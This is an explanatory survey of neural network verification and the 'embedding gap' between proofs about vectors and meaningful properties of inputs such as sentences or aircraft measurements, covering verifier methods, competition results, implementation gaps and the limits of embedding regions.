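# The embedding gap in neural network verification: from meaningful specifications to properties of vectors

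## How neural networks are verified

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's outputs satisfy a stated condition for every input in a stated region. Unlike testing, which checks one input at a time, a proof also covers the inputs that nobody thought to try. A network's inputs are always vectors, meaning lists of numbers, but the people who want the proof usually care about something else, such as what a sentence asks, how far away an aircraft is, or whether a picture shows a pedestrian. The *embedding gap* is the lack of a dependable link between the vectors and the things people care about.

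### The verification question

A neural network is a function f that takes m numbers and returns n numbers, written f: ℝᵐ → ℝⁿ. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines it as a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants called biases, and applies an activation function to the result. Verification research has mostly studied the activation function ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training sets them, and they stay fixed during verification.

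A property of the network has two parts: a condition P on the input vector and a condition Q on the output vector. In the formulation of Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, the verifier has to decide whether the following is true:

for every x in ℝᵐ, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds.

A vector x for which P(x) holds and Q(f(x)) fails is a counterexample, and one is enough to refute the property. Verifiers usually search for a counterexample, and if they can show that none exists, they have proved the property. P and Q are mostly linear inequalities, and the most common P is a hyper-rectangle, which sets a lower and an upper bound in each dimension. Most tools read P and Q from a file in a shared query language, VNN-LIB.

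This question does not refer to what x represents. Bollig points out how hard it would be to write a formula for when a picture represents a dog; anyone who could write one would probably not need the network. So P and Q have to be conditions on numbers that someone can state.

### How verifiers search for an answer

Bollig's notes include a tiny network that computes the larger of two numbers, and it is small enough to verify by hand. It has three ReLU neurons, and its output is

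ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

Suppose x₁ lies between −1 and 1, x₂ lies between 0 and 1, and the property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.5. The property is true because neither input exceeds 1, but the verifier has to establish this from the weights.

*Constraint solving* encodes the network as logical statements. For each ReLU neuron, the statement is that either its input z is at least zero and it outputs z, or z is negative and it outputs zero. The solver looks for numbers that satisfy all these statements together with P and the negation of Q. Each neuron has two cases, so three hundred neurons give up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and the solver has to rule them out in bulk. The tool NeuralSAT, for instance, records each combination of neuron states it finds to be impossible and skips every later branch that contains it. However, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with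 Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) notes that the paper on Reluplex, an early verifier, proved robustness verification of ReLU networks to be NP-complete. No known algorithm for NP-complete problems avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

*Bound propagation* computes a range for each neuron instead of splitting into cases. In its simplest form, the ranges are intervals. In the example, x₁ − x₂ is smallest at −1 − 1 = −2 and largest at 1 − 0 = 1, so the first neuron's input lies in [−2, 1]. ReLU cuts off the negative part and leaves [0, 1]. The second neuron passes x₂ through unchanged, so its range is also [0, 1], and the third always outputs zero because −x₂ is never positive. Adding these up puts the output in [0, 2]. This is correct but loose, since the true range is [0, 1], and an upper bound of 2 does not prove that the output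 stays below 1.5. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the first two neurons as independent, even though the first can reach 1 only when x₂ is 0 and the second only when x₂ is 1.

A tighter method, CROWN, bounds each neuron by a linear expression and rewrites those expressions in terms of the original inputs. When a ReLU neuron's input z ranges from a negative l to a positive u, the output is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the straight line joining the two ends of the curve. With l = −2 and u = 1, the first neuron outputs at most (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/3. Adding x₂ gives (x₁ + 2x₂ + 2)/3, which is at most 5/3, or about 1.67. This bound is tighter than 2 but still not tight enough.

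*Branch and bound* tightens the bounds further by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately. Only the first neuron is undecided here. If x₁ ≥ x₂, it passes its input through, and the output is (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, it outputs zero, and the network's output is x₂, which is also at most 1. Both cases stay under 1.5, which proves the property. In a large network, thousands of neurons may be undecided, and each split can double the number of cases.

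In practice, tools combine these approaches. α,β-CROWN uses linear bounds with branch and bound, computes bounds for thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU), and passes some problems on smaller networks to a mixed-integer solver. Other tools push geometric shapes through the network layer by layer and check whether the resulting shape touches the forbidden outputs.

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. Interval bounds and CROWN by themselves are sound but *incomplete*. When they stop at 2 or 1.67, the result is "unknown", not "false". Adding branch and bound makes the method complete for ReLU networks, though it may still return no answer within a time limit.

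Soundness is a property of the algorithm, and the program that implements it can still have bugs. The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Its 2025 edition included a benchmark of 50 queries, every one with a hidden counterexample. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) write in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that one tool, NeuralSAT, wrongly reported 12 of them as proved, and another, CORA, 18. The organisers also found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, because the two machines rounded numbers differently. As a longer-term goal, they want tools to output proofs that other programs can check.

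### Robustness and domain properties

Most queries in the field concern *local robustness*. Take one input x̂, such as a photograph that the network classifies correctly, and ask whether the classification survives every small change to it. The set of vectors within distance ε of x̂ is the *ε-ball* around it. Cordeiro and colleagues write the property as

for every x, if ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ,

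where ε and δ are small constants and ‖·‖ measures distance. For a classifier, the second half usually becomes the demand that x receive the same class as x̂. Distance often means the largest change in any single coordinate, in which case the "ball" is really a cube. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses ε = 1/255 on small colour images, so that each of 3,072 pixel values may move by one step on the usual 256-level scale, all at the same time. The interest in such changes goes back to the discovery that alterations too small for a person to notice can flip an image classifier's decision.

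Robustness is popular partly because it is easy to state. Cordeiro and colleagues class it as a *geometric* property, meaning that it doesn't depend on what the data mean. The same formula applies to a photograph, a malware file or a sensor reading. However, each proof covers only the inputs around one chosen point, so each new photograph needs its own query.

A *domain-specific* property is based on what the numbers stand for. The standard example, and the oldest benchmark in the field, is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to an aircraft to prevent collisions. Each network receives five measurements of the aircraft relative to an intruder (distance, angles and speeds) and returns a score for each of five possible advisories: strong left, weak left, strong right, weak right, and "clear of conflict". The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

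The engineers who designed the collision avoidance software wrote the original properties. Property 3 requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. As a query, P becomes five intervals, one per measurement, and Q requires that the score for "clear of conflict" not be the lowest. Someone had to decide which angles count as "directly ahead". The query then covered every encounter within the intervals, whether or not it appears in any dataset, and a pilot could read the result and understand what it guaranteed.

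### Where the vectors come from

Property 3 is readable because each input number corresponds to a physical quantity. A function must still convert these quantities into the numbers the network receives. This is the *embedding function*, written e, and its output vectors lie in the *embedding space*. Embedding functions come in two very different kinds.

One kind of embedding is a fixed formula. Networks usually train better on numbers of similar size, so engineers *normalise* a measurement by subtracting a typical value and dividing by the width of its range. Suppose a network receives a distance of d metres as (d − 20,000)/60,000. A distance of 5,000 metres becomes −0.25, and reversing the formula recovers the 5,000. The formula maps any interval of distances exactly onto an interval of normalised numbers.

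The other kind is itself a trained network. A sentence has no natural position on a number line, so developers train an encoder to map each sentence to a vector, aiming to place sentences with similar meanings near each other. In the VNN-COMP benchmark safeNLP, an encoder called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a vector of 30 numbers, and a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons sorts the vectors into two classes. One of the benchmark's two datasets concerns people asking a chatbot whether it is human, and the other concerns medical questions. The verifier receives only the classifier and hyper-rectangles built around the vectors of reworded sentences, so its proofs don't cover Sentence-BERT. No simple formula converts a vector back into a sentence. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 safeNLP queries. It proved 433 and found a counterexample, in the form of a list of 30 numbers,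 for each of the other 647.

### What verifiers can handle now

The two latest competition reports, one by Kaulen and colleagues and the other, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), give a fair picture of the scale that verification has reached. In the selection below, a query counts as settled if the tool found a proof or a counterexample within the time limit.

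| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Input numbers | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Sentence classifier | about 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 (2025) |
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 (2026) |
| ViT | Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 (2025) |
| CIFAR-100 | Convolutional image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 (2026) |
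| TinyImageNet | Convolutional image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 (2025) |
| VGG16 | Convolutional image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 (2025) |

Verification tools have improved considerably. Some ACAS Xu queries originally took days, and others never finished, but in 2026 three tools settled all of them with a limit of about two minutes per query. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN settled 129 queries in 2025 and 160 in 2026. It won the competition in both years, and in the 2026 main track it settled 3,164 queries and returned one incorrect result. The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

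The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its 18 queries let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller, yet the best tool failed to settle more than a third of their queries. The benchmark's designers had already removed the queries that simple bounds could settle, leaving only the harder ones. Networks trained to be provably robust can also be difficult to verify. On a new 2026 benchmark of such networks, the best tool settled 38 of 60 queries.

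Memory also limits bound propagation, which normally needs the weights and the coefficients of all those linear expressions to fit on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights alone take about 4 gigabytes for one layer of 262,144 neurons with 4,096 inputs. They spread the stored weights over two GPUs, which cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks without changing the bounds. Splitting the calculation as well halved peak memory, but in their deepest test network the bounds differed from the single-GPU result by more than 700, which makes them useless for most proofs.

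Large language models are far too large for current verifiers. They are transformers, and the two transformers in the ViT benchmark have only two or three layers, few attention heads (the components that relate parts of the input to one another) and a simpler normalisation step, all chosen to make verification feasible. A language model with one billion parameters, small by current standards, is about 13,000 times the size of the larger one. None of the networks in the two reports is a language model, although Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper that aims to verify large GPT models. safeNLP fits these limits because the verifier works only on the 4,000 parameters that come after the embedding. The language model produces the embedding, and no proof covers that step.

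## What the embedding gap is

The embedding gap lies somewhere between a proof about vectors and a conclusion about real conversations or aircraft. Writing down every step between the two helps locate it.

### Three lemmas

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) starts from an ordinary program, s, that needs a function nobody knows how to write by hand, such as one that picks the best advisory for any encounter between two aircraft. The function's inputs, as people understand them, make up the *problem space*. Developers train a network f to approximate the function, but f only turns vectors into vectors. The embedding function e therefore converts each input into a vector, and the *unembedding function* u converts the network's output vector back into a meaningful result. In ACAS Xu, u picks the advisory with the lowest score.

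The combination u∘f∘e (apply e, then f, then u) is the *solution*, and the complete program is s(u∘f∘e). A safety argument needs a property at each level:

- The *system property* Ψ concerns the whole program. For example, the two aircraft never collide.
- The *solution property* Φ concerns u∘f∘e, in problem-space terms. Property 3 of ACAS Xu, on when not to advise "clear of conflict", is an example. A full safety argument would need many such requirements.
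- The *network property* Ξ concerns f alone. For Property 3, it is the query that the verifier receives, in normalised numbers.

The proof then splits into three lemmas:

1. For every function h, if Φ(h) holds, then Ψ(s(h)) holds.
2. For every network g, if Ξ(g) holds, then Φ(u∘g∘e) holds.
3. Ξ(f) holds.

The lemmas fit together from the bottom up. Lemma 3 establishes the network property for the trained network f. Substituting f for g in lemma 2 gives the solution property, Φ(u∘f∘e). Substituting u∘f∘e for h in lemma 1 then gives Ψ(s(u∘f∘e)), the system property that people wanted to know about.

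Lemmas 1 and 2 begin with "for every" and don't mention the trained network, so their proofs remain valid after retraining. Only lemma 3 needs to be checked again.

A system property about aircraft or cars also depends on a model of the physical world. A later version of the decomposition, in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026), makes this explicit by separating the conventional software from the world it operates in. The paper's theorem about a car in a crosswind, for instance, assumes a limit on the car's sensor error. If the real error exceeds that limit, the car may leave the road even though all the lemmas remain true.

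### Why the middle lemma is hard

Many properties Φ require a certain result for every input in a set A. If Ξ requires the corresponding output for every vector in a region R, then lemma 2 holds when R contains e(a) for every a in A. Such a region *covers* A.

Coverage is easy to check for a distance. Suppose A is all distances from 1,500 to 1,800 metres. The earlier formula, (d − 20,000)/60,000, increases steadily with d, so converting the two ends is enough, and any interval that contains everything from −0.3084 to −0.3033 covers A. Coverage is harder to check when A is all the sentences that ask a chatbot whether it is human, because nobody has a complete list of them or a formula that defines them, and e is a trained language model.

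Neither of the two main families of proof tools was built for lemma 2. Neural network verifiers are made for lemma 3. Their queries contain only variables for the network's inputs and outputs, so they cannot represent a sentence or the code that computes e and u.

Verifiers also handle discrete data badly. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input with two possible values, "Yes" and "No", which e encodes as 0.0 and 1.0. An exact query needs the condition "x = 0 or x = 1", and each "or" makes verification take much more computation. Ten such inputs have 1,024 combinations. The usual workaround is to write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, which also allows values such as 0.97 that mean neither yes nor no. This is safe, because a proof for the whole interval covers both real answers. However, the verifier may find a violation only at 0.97. This would be a *spurious counterexample*, a vector that violates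 the network property but corresponds to no real input. The proof then fails even though the solution behaves correctly on every input it can receive.

*Interactive theorem provers*, such as Agda, Rocq and Isabelle/HOL, have the opposite strengths. A person constructs a proof and the computer checks each step. These programs can handle discrete data, ordinary code and arguments about what happens over unlimited time, so they suit lemma 1, but they cannot handle large networks. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest network verified entirely inside one as of 2024 had a few hundred neurons. According to the 2026 paper, earlier attempts in three theorem provers also supported only three of the operations from which developers build networks, while the PyTorch format has about 3,500.

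Lemma 2 doesn't include the trained network, but it does include Ξ, which grows with the number of inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a robustness property for an image classifier that takes one line to write in mathematics and a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB. A person cannot usefully guide a proof that involves thousands of bounds on separate coordinates. This is even harder with a sentence encoder, because a single coordinate usually has no meaning that anyone could reason about.

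A better programming language would not by itself solve the problem. Cordeiro and colleagues consider a single language that could express the network, the conversions and the proofs together. In one sense this would remove the gap, because every change of representation would appear in the code as an explicit conversion. But someone would still have to show that each conversion preserves the property.

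### The danger of writing the specification three times

Networks often fail to learn a property such as Property 3 from examples alone, so developers also express it as a loss function, which scores how badly the network violates the property, and train the network to lower the score. They then need the same specification as a loss function for the training tool, a query for the verifier and a logical statement for the theorem prover. Each tool has its own format and rules for what a formula means. Daggitt and colleagues point out that developers often have to write the specification three times and judge informally that the versions agree.

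If only the loss function encodes a different property, the main result is wasted effort, because the network is trained for one property and then fails verification for another. Cordeiro and colleagues report that researchers have found such mismatches even for simple robustness properties.

A mismatch between the query and the theorem prover is more dangerous, because both tools still report success. Suppose the program normalises distances with (d − 20,000)/60,000, but the person who writes the query types 19,000 by mistake. The range from 1,500 to 1,800 metres becomes −0.2917 to −0.2867, and the verifier proves the property for those vectors. In the running program, those vectors stand for aircraft between 2,500 and 2,800 metres away. The theorem prover still treats the proof as covering 1,500 to 1,800 metres, so aircraft in that range have no guarantee.

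Daggitt and colleagues know of only one earlier project, by Teuber and others, that split the verification of a physical system with a neural controller in this way. Teuber and others used one tool for the network and another for the system, then combined the two results with pen and paper. Vehicle, the tool the 2024 paper is named after, instead translates a single specification into all three forms. This removes the hand copying, but users now have to trust the translator.

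### One term, several problems

Researchers had described the problem before it was called the embedding gap. Presenting an early version of Vehicle, Komendantskaya (2022) and four co-authors wrote that researchers had connected verifiers to theorem provers for individual systems but had no general method for doing so. The 2024 Vehicle paper uses the term "embedding gap" for the lack of techniques for linking a meaningful problem-space property to an equivalent one in the embedding space. In the published version, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) describe the gap as a problem that arises when combining proofs about the neural and conventional parts of a program.

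Other papers use the term more narrowly or more loosely. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) applies it to a translation between two sets of variables. In its example, the user's specification is about two positive numbers, a₀ and a₁, but the network receives their sum x₀ and difference x₁. A query can only contain x₀ and x₁, so the condition a₀ > 0 must be written as ½(x₀ + x₁) > 0. The Vehicle tutorial uses the term for any mismatch between the units people think in and the numbers a network receives.

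Researchers who work on language mean something else by the term. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) uses it in two senses at once. The mathematical sense is that e has no inverse. Infinitely many vectors lie between the embeddings of any two sentences, and most of them are not the embedding of any sentence. A verifier can therefore prove a property for a region that contains the embeddings of few sentences or none. The proof is correct but of very little use to someone who wants to know how a chatbot will respond.

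In their other sense, the embedding gap is that sentences with different meanings can have embeddings in the same region. Casadio and colleagues start with a region around the embedding of "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", which asks whether the chatbot is human. They asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase it, and one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks that. If the new sentence's embedding falls inside the region, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier will get the sentence wrong. Such a proof is harmful, whereas vectors that correspond to no sentence only make a proof less useful or harder to obtain.

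These problems can occur separately. A normalised distance avoids meaningless vectors and misplaced meanings, because every number in the permitted range corresponds to exactly one distance and nearby distances have nearby numbers. Someone still has to translate the property correctly from metres to normalised numbers, so a small gap remains in the Vehicle papers' sense. A sentence encoder has all of the problems. For language and images, as Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge, there is also no precise definition of correct behaviour, so it isn't clear how to write Φ, let alone translate it.

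### The implementation gap

The embedding gap, between Ξ and Φ, is separate from the gap between the network that the verifier analyses and the one that runs. Verifiers usually read networks in the ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) file format. If f* is the ONNX version, the verifier proves Ξ(f*), but lemma 3 needs Ξ(f). Cordeiro and colleagues call this second gap the *implementation gap* and note that most publications in the field assume that the guarantee carries over from f* to f.

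The conversion is part of the trouble because it is largely manual and unverified. ONNX has no formal semantics, meaning no precise mathematical definition of what each operation computes. Its documentation for convolution, a basic operation in image networks, gives no formula. A working group formed in 2024 to define part of the format precisely, but *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group has not announced a release date. The paper introduces a new version of the query language, which adds a formal semantics and a way for users to declare which type of number a network uses.

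Arithmetic causes the other part. Verifiers generally reason about real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. Because of this rounding, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), and ONNX doesn't record the order of additions. Rounding can also change how simple functions behave. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit floating point.

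An attacker can exploit even such small differences. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic they run on and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. A proof about real numbers is therefore not by itself a proof about the deployed network. Because these networks were sabotaged deliberately, the result does not show how often ordinary networks violate a proven property by accident.

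The same gap can exist inside a verifier. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) describes a formal proof about the part of the VERAPAK verifier that divides a region into smaller ones. The proof is about a model that uses real numbers, but the tool is Python code that uses floating-point numbers. The researchers test the code against the model with automatically generated inputs, which increases confidence that the code matches the model but doesn't prove it.

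*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to narrow the implementation gap from the other direction. It lets developers define and run networks within Lean 4, a programming language that is also an interactive theorem prover. A network becomes a graph of operations with one precise definition, and the same graph is used to run the network, train it and check bounds on its outputs. Users can interpret the graph with exact or 32-bit floating-point numbers. Fast computation on a GPU still relies on unverified outside code, which TorchLean marks as code that users have to trust.

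Closing one gap does not close the other. A proof about a sentence classifier could account for every rounding error and still concern a region that contains no sentences, and a perfect translation from metres to normalised numbers does not address rounding inside the network. The two gaps overlap in preprocessing, the code that prepares inputs for the network. Preprocessing is part of e, so e has its own implementation gap. George and colleagues list preprocessing mistakes among the common bugs that can change which property a proof is about.

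### The inverse feature-mapping problem

Security researchers faced a similar problem before the term "embedding gap" appeared. A malware detector turns each program into a vector of features and classifies the vector. An attacker can calculate how to change the vector so that the detector accepts it, but then needs a working program with those features. Finding such a program is the *inverse feature-mapping problem*.

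In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) write the feature mapping as φ, which plays the same role as e. If φ has an inverse, the attacker can convert the vector straight back into an input. If φ is differentiable but has no inverse, the attacker can calculate how small changes to the input affect the vector and use this to choose which changes to make, such as which pixels of an image to alter. For software, φ is usually neither invertible nor differentiable, so the attacker has to edit the program, compute its new features and try again. Edits can also change features the attacker didn't want to change, which Pierazzi and colleagues call *side-effect features*.

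The mathematics is close to that of the embedding gap, but an attacker needs only one real object that fools the classifier, while a verifier using Lemma 2 must establish a property of every object in a set. The lemma uses e only in the forward direction, to map each input into the region, so a proof doesn't require an inverse. The inverse matters when the verifier finds a counterexample and someone wants to know whether it corresponds to a real object. For example, each of α,β-CROWN's counterexamples on safeNLP may or may not be the embedding of a sentence.

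Attacks and verification also need different evidence about meaning. Pierazzi and colleagues require an altered program to keep its original behaviour, but no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so they use a set of tests instead. Testing is reasonable for an attacker, who has one finished program to check. A claim that a region covers every rewording of a question still depends on the rewordings nobody thought of, however many are tested.

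## Why regions of vectors fail to match meanings

A proof about a region R applies to a set S of inputs, such as all the sentences that ask a chatbot whether it is human, when R contains the vector of every input in S.

If R misses the embedding of even one input in S, the result no longer applies to all of S. Suppose R is a hyper-rectangle and b is an input in S whose embedding e(b) lies outside it. Then e(b) violates at least one of the bounds; say its third coordinate exceeds the upper bound c. We can add a neuron that computes ReLU(x₃ − c) and use a large multiple of its output to raise the score of a wrong class. The neuron outputs zero everywhere in R, so the altered network still passes verification, but it gets b wrong. Lemma 2 has to hold for every network with the proved property, so it is false for this R. The trained network may well get b right, but the proof doesn't show that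 it does.

A proof with incomplete coverage still holds for every input whose embedding falls inside R. It is easy to check whether a given sentence qualifies by embedding it and comparing each coordinate with the bounds, but it is harder to list all the sentences that would pass this check.

Coverage can fail even when the embedding is a simple formula. The car controller in Daggitt and colleagues' crosswind example receives position readings between −4 and 4 metres, normalised as (x + 4)/8. For the safety argument, a property must hold for all readings within 3.25 metres of the centre of the road, which become the interval from 0.09375 to 0.90625. If someone rounded these bounds to 0.1 and 0.9, the verifier would only check readings up to 3.2 metres from the centre, leaving the last five centimetres on each side unverified. Daggitt and colleagues argue that a tool should derive the network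 property from the requirement and the embedding function, because people are bad at reasoning about numbers without units.

### The cost of a region that is too large

The obvious remedy is a larger region, but verification may then fail because of vectors unrelated to S. The user sees a counterexample x only as a list of numbers, which doesn't show which of three cases applies. If x is the embedding of an input in S, the network has a real fault. If x is the embedding of some other input, the requirement doesn't apply to it. If x is not the embedding of any input, the counterexample is spurious.

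The Yes/No input from Cordeiro and colleagues, with "Yes" encoded as 0 and "No" as 1, can produce a spurious counterexample even in a tiny network. Suppose the network computes

f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x),

which equals |2x − 1|. The requirement is that the output be at least 0.5 for both answers. It holds, since f(0) = f(1) = 1. But if the query relaxes the input to 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, the verifier will find that f(0.5) = 0 and reject the property. More computing time won't help. Unlike the loose bounds that branch and bound can tighten, this is a true violation of the query as written.

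The exact query avoids the problem by checking only 0 and 1, but k inputs that each take n values have nᵏ combinations. Ten inputs with five values each have almost 10 million. The number is far larger for text. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a typical vocabulary has 32,000 of them. There are about 10⁴⁵ possible texts of ten tokens, far too many to list in a query.

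An oversized region can do more harm when verification succeeds than when it fails. Suppose an encoder places two questions about being human at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and an unrelated sentence at (0.5, 0.5). Any convex region that contains both questions, such as a box or a ball, also contains the unrelated sentence. Verification can then succeed only if the network mislabels that sentence. Several smaller regions would avoid this, but might leave gaps between them.

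*Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021) takes a distinction from conventional software checking. A proof needs a description that includes every input the system can receive, while a search for genuine faults needs one that includes only such inputs. A slightly wrong description can meet at most one of these needs.

### Most vectors have no input behind them

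Only finitely many texts exist up to a given length, so their embeddings are a finite set of points and take up none of a hyper-rectangle's volume. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) calls the rest of the space "holes".

Even at the limited precision with which computers store numbers, there are far more possible vectors than short sentences. The safeNLP classifier takes 30 numbers as input, which at 32 bits each have about 2⁹⁶⁰ possible combinations of values. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 2²⁹⁹ texts of twenty tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. So fewer than one vector in 2⁶⁶⁰ could be the embedding of such a text.

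Holes make a proof harder to obtain, though they don't make it wrong. The network is trained only on real embeddings, so there is little reason to expect it to behave well elsewhere, and the verifier will reject the property if even one vector in a hole violates it.

Images differ in that every vector within the permitted range corresponds to an input, because a screen can display any grid of pixel values. But most of these pictures look like static. In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) used a verifier to check whether a classifier of handwritten digits was always confident when it labelled an image as a 7 or an 8. The counterexamples were noise and gave almost no information about how the classifier would handle handwriting.

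Toledo and colleagues tested a classifier of clothing images with four attack methods and three verifiers, first on all possible images and then only on images that a generative model trained on clothing could produce. One of the properties they tested was that whenever the network labels an image "sneaker", it should rank "sandal" above "shirt". To judge whether a counterexample looked like clothing, they passed it through a second, larger model of clothing images and measured how well the output matched the original. The median score was under 0.1 without the restriction and above 0.6 with it. One verifier, nnenum, also proved 25 problems with the restriction and none without it.

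These results support the view that many reported violations concern images nobody would ever submit. It is less clear how many proofs the noise had been blocking, because nnenum had also hit numerical errors on many of the unrestricted problems. The score may also favour the restricted images somewhat, because the scoring model was the same type as the restricting model and was trained on the same dataset.

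### Realistic inputs have no definition

The set of inputs that a network will actually encounter is called the *data manifold*. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that specifications should apply only to this set, since there is no reason to require any particular behaviour outside it. But they add that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of it.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) explains this mismatch using the rule that a car must slow down when a stop sign appears. A formula for the rule would have to describe, in pixels, every position, shape, angle and colour that a stop sign can have. The same difficulty applies to the broader notion of a "realistic road scene".

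The usual substitute, according to Cordeiro and colleagues, is a small region around each training input. These regions leave out real photographs that are unlike anything in the training set, yet they are full of images with pixel noise that no camera would produce. The approach is also unwieldy, because training sets contain from thousands to hundreds of millions of items.

If real inputs lay on a manifold, which is a smooth surface, an equation might describe that surface. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether the vectors that four language models assign to tokens lie on such a surface. Their method counts how many tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. On a smooth surface of dimension d, the count grows roughly as rᵈ, so a log-log plot of the count against r is a straight line with slope d. A sudden change of slope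 means that the dimension changes nearby or that the surface bends very sharply.

All four models had tokens where the slope changed too much to be due to chance. In three of them, the slope also increased with distance at some tokens, which also rules out a more permissive kind of smooth structure. Robinson and colleagues suggest that words with several meanings may cause some of these irregularities. The test covered only single tokens, so it doesn't show what sentence embeddings look like, but it makes a simple equation for them seem less likely.

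### Encoders place unlike sentences together

Even with a complete list of the sentences in S, the region could still include texts that don't belong in S, because encoders learn to place related texts near each other, and related texts can require different answers.

In the chatbot example from Casadio and colleagues, the original sentence is mostly small talk about chatting, and only its last three words, "are you one?", require the chatbot to disclose that it is a machine. Vicuna's faulty rewording kept the small talk but dropped the question. An encoder that responds mainly to topic is therefore likely to place the two sentences close together, despite their different meanings.

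The bad sentence can enter the region in two ways. If a developer builds the region around the original and all of Vicuna's rewordings, the faulty one is inside by construction, and a better encoder wouldn't help. If the developer removes it from the list first, its embedding may still fall among those of the correct rewordings, which is a fault in the encoder. In both cases, a successful proof guarantees the wrong answer. Casadio and colleagues propose measuring how often this happens as the rate of *embedding error*.

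Encoders can also place sentences with the same meaning far apart, which reduces coverage. A region drawn around a few polite, well-spelled questions may miss the same question in slang. Enlarging the region to include the slang version makes it more likely to also include sentences with different meanings.

### Sameness of meaning has no agreed test

So far S has been a definite set that is hard to describe, but for language it is often unclear what belongs in S. Casadio and colleagues point out that replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another, although many lists of substitutions would treat the two words as near-synonyms. Small changes can also add up, so that the last sentence in a chain of rewordings has little to do with the first, even though each is an acceptable version of the one before.

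R-U-A-Robot, the dataset behind the chatbot example, illustrates this uncertainty. Of its 6,800 sentences, 2,720 are questions about whether the chatbot is human, 3,400 are not, and 680 are ambiguous. One query in the dataset, "I'm a man, what about you?", could be about being human or about gender. Casadio and colleagues count the ambiguous sentences as questions about being human because they consider it better to disclose too often than too rarely. This is sensible for a chatbot with a legal duty to disclose, but it is still a choice, and the ambiguous sentences make up a fifth of the resulting class. Someone who made the opposite choice would need different regions, and a proof for one version of S would guarantee answers that are errors under the other.

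Better encoders or verifiers cannot remove this problem, because people have to decide what the requirement means, and a verifier can only check the version they choose.

### Whether embeddings can be inverted

Casadio and colleagues argue that people cannot easily tell which sentences a region contains, because the embedding function has no inverse. Research on recovering text from embeddings seems at first to contradict them.

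Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, built vec2text, which inverts a vector by searching for the text whose embedding is most similar to it. Trying every text is impossible, so a trained model makes a first guess. The system embeds the guess, and a second model uses the difference between the two vectors to correct the wording. This repeats for up to 50 rounds. With an open encoder called GTR-base, vec2text recovered 92 per cent of 32-token passages exactly. It did much worse on longer texts, recovering only 8 per cent exactly with an OpenAI encoder and passages of about 81 tokens.

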